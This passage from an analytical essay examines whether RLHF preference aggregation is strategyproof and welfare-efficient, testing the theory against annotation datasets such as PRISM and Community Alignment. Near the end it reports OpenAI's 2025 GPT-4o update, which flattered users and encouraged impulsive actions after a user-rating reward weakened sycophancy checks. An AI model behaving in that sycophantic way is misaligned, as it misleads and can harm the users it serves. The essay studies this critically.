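Some loss is unavoidable if each person answers only one comparison, because different populations can produce identical data. Suppose a fifth of people prefer A by 4 in reward units and the rest prefer B by 0.49. A then wins half the comparisons, and the average reward favors A by 0.41. If we swap A and B, A still wins half the comparisons, but now B is better by 0.41. No amount of such data can tell the developer which population answered. Gölz and colleagues prove that every method then has a distortion of at least

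(t/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵗ)/(1 − e⁻ᵗ)

| t | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of the best welfare guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 20% |

Ordinary RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about t for large t, and at most a multiple of t², if the policy may move any distance from the starting model. If the policy must stay within a fixed distance, the distortion can grow exponentially with t, and it can be unlimited for a given t when the two outputs in a comparison are not drawn independently. Direct Preference Optimization has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

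Nash Learning from Human Feedback does better. It looks for a policy that, on average, wins at least half of its comparisons against any other allowed policy. Its distortion is about t/2 for large t, which matches the lower limit, even when the policy must stay close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues assume that people answer honestly, so this guarantee does not cover cases where they lie.

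These guarantees do not depend on the number of people or outputs, whereas a strategyproof rule may be able to guarantee only 1/k of the best welfare. But the guarantee for pooled training weakens as t grows, because consistent answers reveal which output people prefer but very little about how strongly they prefer it. Fully consistent answers also make pooled training strategyproof in the pairwise setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues. The distortion figures are not directly comparable with the percentages for the four datasets, because the distortion figures describe worst cases and measure welfare from the lowest possible utility, while the percentages measure it from a coin toss.

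When pooled training already amounts to random dictatorship, as it can with fully decisive labelers, switching to the lottery loses no welfare. When honest answers are noisy, either method can produce higher welfare. In the 60/40 example, pooled training does better, with welfare of 0.08 against −0.07 for the lottery. But if every labeler prefers A by 1, pooled training picks A only 73% of the time and keeps 46% of the available welfare, while the lottery always picks A and keeps all of it. Wojtowicz and colleagues' table of losses covers only the lottery, so it does not show which method would do better on their four datasets.

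## Whether the assumptions fit real annotation

Theorem 4.1 limits what a labeler can gain by lying under the median rule, but the limit means little unless she answers many comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset and compared it with two earlier ones, HH and PRISM. HH contains judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic published in 2022. PRISM contains the choices of 1,500 people from 75 countries, recruited through the online platform Prolific, according to *PRISM-X* (2026).

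| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Comparisons per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 (average) |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 (median) |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 (median) |

### How large the bound is in practice

The bound depends mainly on √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. The next table uses the values of n from the table above and sets d to 15, as in Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis of Community Alignment. It includes the theorem's factor for the size of rewards, which is about 5 for rewards up to 1 and about 150 for rewards up to 5. It sets the coverage coefficient and the remaining constant to 1 and omits the logarithm.

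| Dataset | √(d/n) | Bound, rewards up to 1 | Bound, rewards up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.89 | 4.5 | 134 |
| Community Alignment | 0.47 | 2.4 | 71 |
| HH | 0.10 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Most that any lie could gain | | 2 | 10 |

If rewards run from −1 to 1, a labeler can gain at most 2 by lying, so a bound above 2 is uninformative. Only HH gives an informative bound, and only with the smaller reward range. Reducing the bound to 5% of the largest possible gain would take about 39,000 comparisons per labeler with rewards up to 1, and about 1.4 million with rewards up to 5.

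These figures mostly understate the bound. The coverage coefficient was 1.4 in the earlier two-feature example, but it would be 3.9 with 15 features of the same kind. The logarithm would add about another third for Community Alignment. However, annotators in that dataset chose among four responses, which gives more information than a choice between two. Even if each choice counted as three separate comparisons, the bound would fall only from 2.4 to 1.4.

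Labelers may have little to gain even when the bound is useless, so it helps to estimate the error directly. Suppose a labeler is nearly indifferent between most outputs, and the two outputs in each of her pairs differ by 1 in a given feature, independently of the other features. After 67 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for her weight on that feature extends about 0.48 to either side of the estimate. After 19, it extends about 0.90. A weight of 0.48 raises the chance that she picks the output with more of the feature from 50% to 62%, which is not negligible.

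If the median rule used intervals of this width for everyone, it would leave a feature at 0 unless the median estimate was more than 0.48 from zero. Recruiting more labelers would not help, because the rule takes the median of the intervals' ends and each interval would stay just as wide. The rule also needs all the intervals to contain their true values at once, which, with 3,603 labelers and 15 features, would widen each interval to roughly 1.2 on either side.

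### Which comparisons people see

Even many answers from a labeler reveal little if the responses being compared hardly differ in what people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues looked at two dimensions of values from an international survey: secular-rational against traditional, and self-expression against survival, meaning an emphasis on economic and physical security. They sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values. When they instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

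If a comparison shows how someone feels about traditional values only when the set of responses includes a traditional one, then about 10 of 67 comparisons are useful with ordinary sampling and about 40 are useful with the diverse prompt. The diverse prompt therefore halves the estimation error without extra questions.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests this matters in practice. They trained Llama models to favor one of the four values at a time, using PRISM's prompts and a GPT-4o-based judge in place of human labelers. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models barely changed. With responses from the diverse prompt, the fine-tuned models beat the original models about 70% to 90% of the time. The judge applied the same standard in both cases, so the difference came from the responses it chose from.

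Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that each labeler judges a predetermined set of pairs. Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment worked this way, because people held conversations with the models. In Community Alignment, annotators wrote every prompt after the first turn. In PRISM, the responses in later turns came from the model the person had preferred in the first turn, so that choice affected which pairs they saw next.

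This also lets a labeler influence the result by steering the conversation toward topics she cares about, or by picking a response because she wants to see more from the model that wrote it. Her coverage coefficient then depends on her own behavior, although the preprint treats it as outside her control. The guarantee for pooled training has a similar problem because it requires the queries and each person's share of the answers to be fixed before anyone responds.

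### Whether a language model can set features independently

The box assumption requires the system to be able to reach every corner of the box, and with 15 features there are 32,768 corners. Some corners combine features that can't occur together. According to *PRISM-X*, PRISM's models had instructions to keep their responses under 50 words. A system with that limit can't give both 40 words of detail and 40 words of warnings.

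For a system that chooses between two given outputs, the theorem by Wojtowicz and colleagues on possible impacts implies that the reachable feature levels form a box only if the two outputs on every query differ in a single feature. Two kidney patients usually differ in several, so the box assumption fails for choices between patients.

A language model that writes its own answers has more freedom. The fine-tuning experiment shows that training can move a model toward traditional values or toward self-expression, though its default answers rarely express traditional values. But the experiment moved the model along only one dimension at a time. To test the box assumption, researchers would have to train it toward both values at once and check whether it reached the same level on each as when it was trained toward them separately.

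Linear rewards are also questionable for values like these. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among a balanced response, one response from each end of a value dimension, and a default response from Llama. When choices of the default were left out, people's average positions clustered around the balanced point. Someone whose reward is linear in how traditional a response is should prefer one of the extremes, and would choose the balanced response only by chance or because of some other feature.

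We can't tell from the averages alone how common such choices were, because a person who alternated between the extremes would also average out near the middle. If many people preferred balance, representing their preferences would require a squared feature, which violates the box assumption. If their preferences instead had opposite signs and largely canceled out, the median weight could be close to zero. With intervals as wide as those above, the median rule would then often leave the feature unchanged.

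### When training changes the features

Wojtowicz and colleagues computed their features with a frozen text encoder, so annotators' answers could affect only the weights. A developer who trains the whole reward model lets the answers change the features as well. Part of the result for pooled fitting survives this. If the model's last layer is linear and training reaches a best fit without a penalty, then

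E[(μ_q − σ(r̂_q)) x̂_q] = 0

where μ_q is still the fraction of answers favoring A, r̂_q is the fitted reward gap and x̂_q is the difference between the two outputs' learned features. This is the same condition as with fixed features. Measured in the learned features, the model therefore still has the same average effect as letting a random labeler answer each query.

Honesty remains best for a fully decisive labeler if her true reward is linear both in the features the model learns when she is honest and in those it learns when she lies, provided the other conditions, such as matching queries, also hold. A large network might satisfy the linearity condition for common concerns but not for rare ones, since a few people's answers may not be enough for it to learn a feature that only they care about.

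Prediction accuracy alone doesn't show whether the features are adequate. The fitted models for Community Alignment predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. If every reward gap were 1.07, labelers would pick their preferred output only 74.5% of the time, so even a perfect model would do no better. The same accuracy could also occur if people chose consistently, but for reasons the 15 features miss. Showing the same pair to the same person twice would help distinguish these cases, provided she didn't just repeat an answer she remembered.

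### Whether developers know who gave each answer

The median rule requires a record of who gave each answer. PRISM and Community Alignment include one, but Zhang and colleagues list HH as not broken down by annotator. The published version of HH therefore cannot be used with the median rule, although it is the only one of the three datasets with enough comparisons per person for an informative bound. Anthropic may have kept annotator records that it did not release. A platform that pays people by the hour has to know who worked, but the developer may receive the comparisons without names or identifiers.

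Knowing which labeler gave each answer is useful even for pooled fitting. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled fitting can recover the average of everyone's true weights if the developer can weight each person's answers separately on every query. In the first example with three labelers, the average reward gap favored A by 0.33, but the pooled gap favored B by 0.20. Giving the first labeler's answers half the total weight, instead of a third, makes the pooled gap favor A by 0.33.

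However, the developer has to estimate people's preferences before choosing these weights. A labeler's influence then depends on her answers, which gives her a new reason to misreport them.

Records of who took part can also show who is missing. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the labelers represent the population the system will serve. A strategyproof rule makes honesty the best strategy for the labelers, but it doesn't account for the preferences of people outside the pool. *PRISM-X* describes PRISM's sample as diverse but skewed toward White, Western and English-speaking people. In Community Alignment, 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators belong to subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

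### Whether annotators answer strategically

Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives they favor, but neither they nor Wojtowicz and colleagues offer an observed case. The two papers establish when labelers would benefit from lying, but not whether they do lie. Collecting feedback was already difficult. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers and wrote that it was unclear how to collect feedback efficiently and without bias, especially on subjective preferences.

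A paid annotator has little to gain from steering the model. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, at rates set in advance by education and country, so choosing one response over another did not directly change their pay. Each annotator's influence was also small. If 3,603 people contribute equally to a pooled system that chooses between two outputs, a labeler who always picks her preferred output changes the system's choice about once in 16,500 queries, even in the case where exaggeration helps her most. With HH's 115 annotators, the rate would be about once in 530. Someone with strong political views might still care about that influence, because a deployed system answers many people's questions.

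Annotators may also not know how the developer will combine their answers, which makes it risky to submit a false ranking. Exaggerating a preference by answering consistently takes less knowledge, but careful annotators also answer consistently, so consistent answers are poor evidence that someone is being strategic.

The usual quality checks are better at catching carelessness than false preferences. Zhang and colleagues used a training phase, attention tests and human audits of annotators' written explanations, which accompany 44% of the comparisons. But someone who falsely claims to prefer traditional answers can pass an attention test and write a plausible explanation. PRISM's participants described their values and how they wanted AI to behave before talking to the models, but a dishonest participant could make those statements match her choices.

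Instructions can also make people's answers differ from their preferences. Annotators for both datasets were asked for their own preferences, but a developer may instead tell annotators to judge accuracy or safety by a written standard. Under the theory's definition, an annotator who follows that standard against her own taste is misreporting, even though she is doing what she was asked. The average of the fitted rewards would then measure how well a policy meets the standard rather than how much the annotators like it.

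Researchers could test directly for strategic answers by telling one randomly chosen group of annotators that a majority vote will combine their answers, and another that the system will average how strongly they feel. Both groups would judge the same pairs for the same pay. If the second group answered more consistently, that would be evidence of exaggeration. A third group, whose answers would not train anything, would show whether people behave differently when they can influence a model.

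### How much of training rests on human comparisons

Developers also use signals other than human comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model following written principles replaces human labelers in judging harmlessness. The model has no personal stake in the result, but people can still disagree over who writes the principles.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on a mixture of signals. The company first trained the model to imitate good responses written by people or by existing models. It then used reinforcement learning with rewards that reflected correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written Model Spec and whether users liked the answers. By this account, human comparisons were only part of the training, but OpenAI did not say how much weight they had. The account describes a 2025 model,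 and newer ones may use a different mixture.

Extra signals change the incentive to lie. Suppose the developer adds w times the reward from human feedback, r, to a reward r′ from all the other signals. The trained policy is then proportional to

π₀(a | s) · exp(r′(s, a)/β) · exp(w · r(s, a)/β)

This is the policy that human feedback alone would produce with a different starting model and a penalty of β/w. If the other signals do not distinguish between the outputs, giving human feedback less weight works like a stronger penalty. In the five-labeler election with β = 0.5, the dissenters gained from the false ranking unless they liked A almost as much as B. Reducing w from 1 to 1/4 has the same effect as raising β to 2, where they never gain from it.

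But the other signals can also make lying safer. Suppose C, the output that the dissenters falsely promote, contains an error, and a separate accuracy signal practically rules it out. The dissenters then no longer face the risk of getting C, which had discouraged them from lying. With an effective penalty of 2, their false ranking now raises B's share from 45% to 54% and lowers A's, so they benefit whenever they prefer B to A.

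Honest feedback can also cause problems. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its explanation doesn't mention users trying to manipulate the model.

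A strategyproof rule would not have solved this problem, because the median rule also makes the system more agreeable if most users honestly rate agreeable answers higher. The theory assumes that a labeler's answers reflect how much she values the policy, but a quick rating may reflect only how an answer feels at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI announced plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Small tests before the release had the same weakness, since users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

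User ratings also fit the median rule poorly. Users give a thumbs-up to a single response instead of comparing two, and ten ratings from one person are too few to determine 15 weights. Yet users have a more direct reason than paid annotators to answer strategically, because they use the resulting system. An organized group's influence on the system would depend on the group's share of the ratings and the weight given to user ratings in training, and OpenAI published neither figure.
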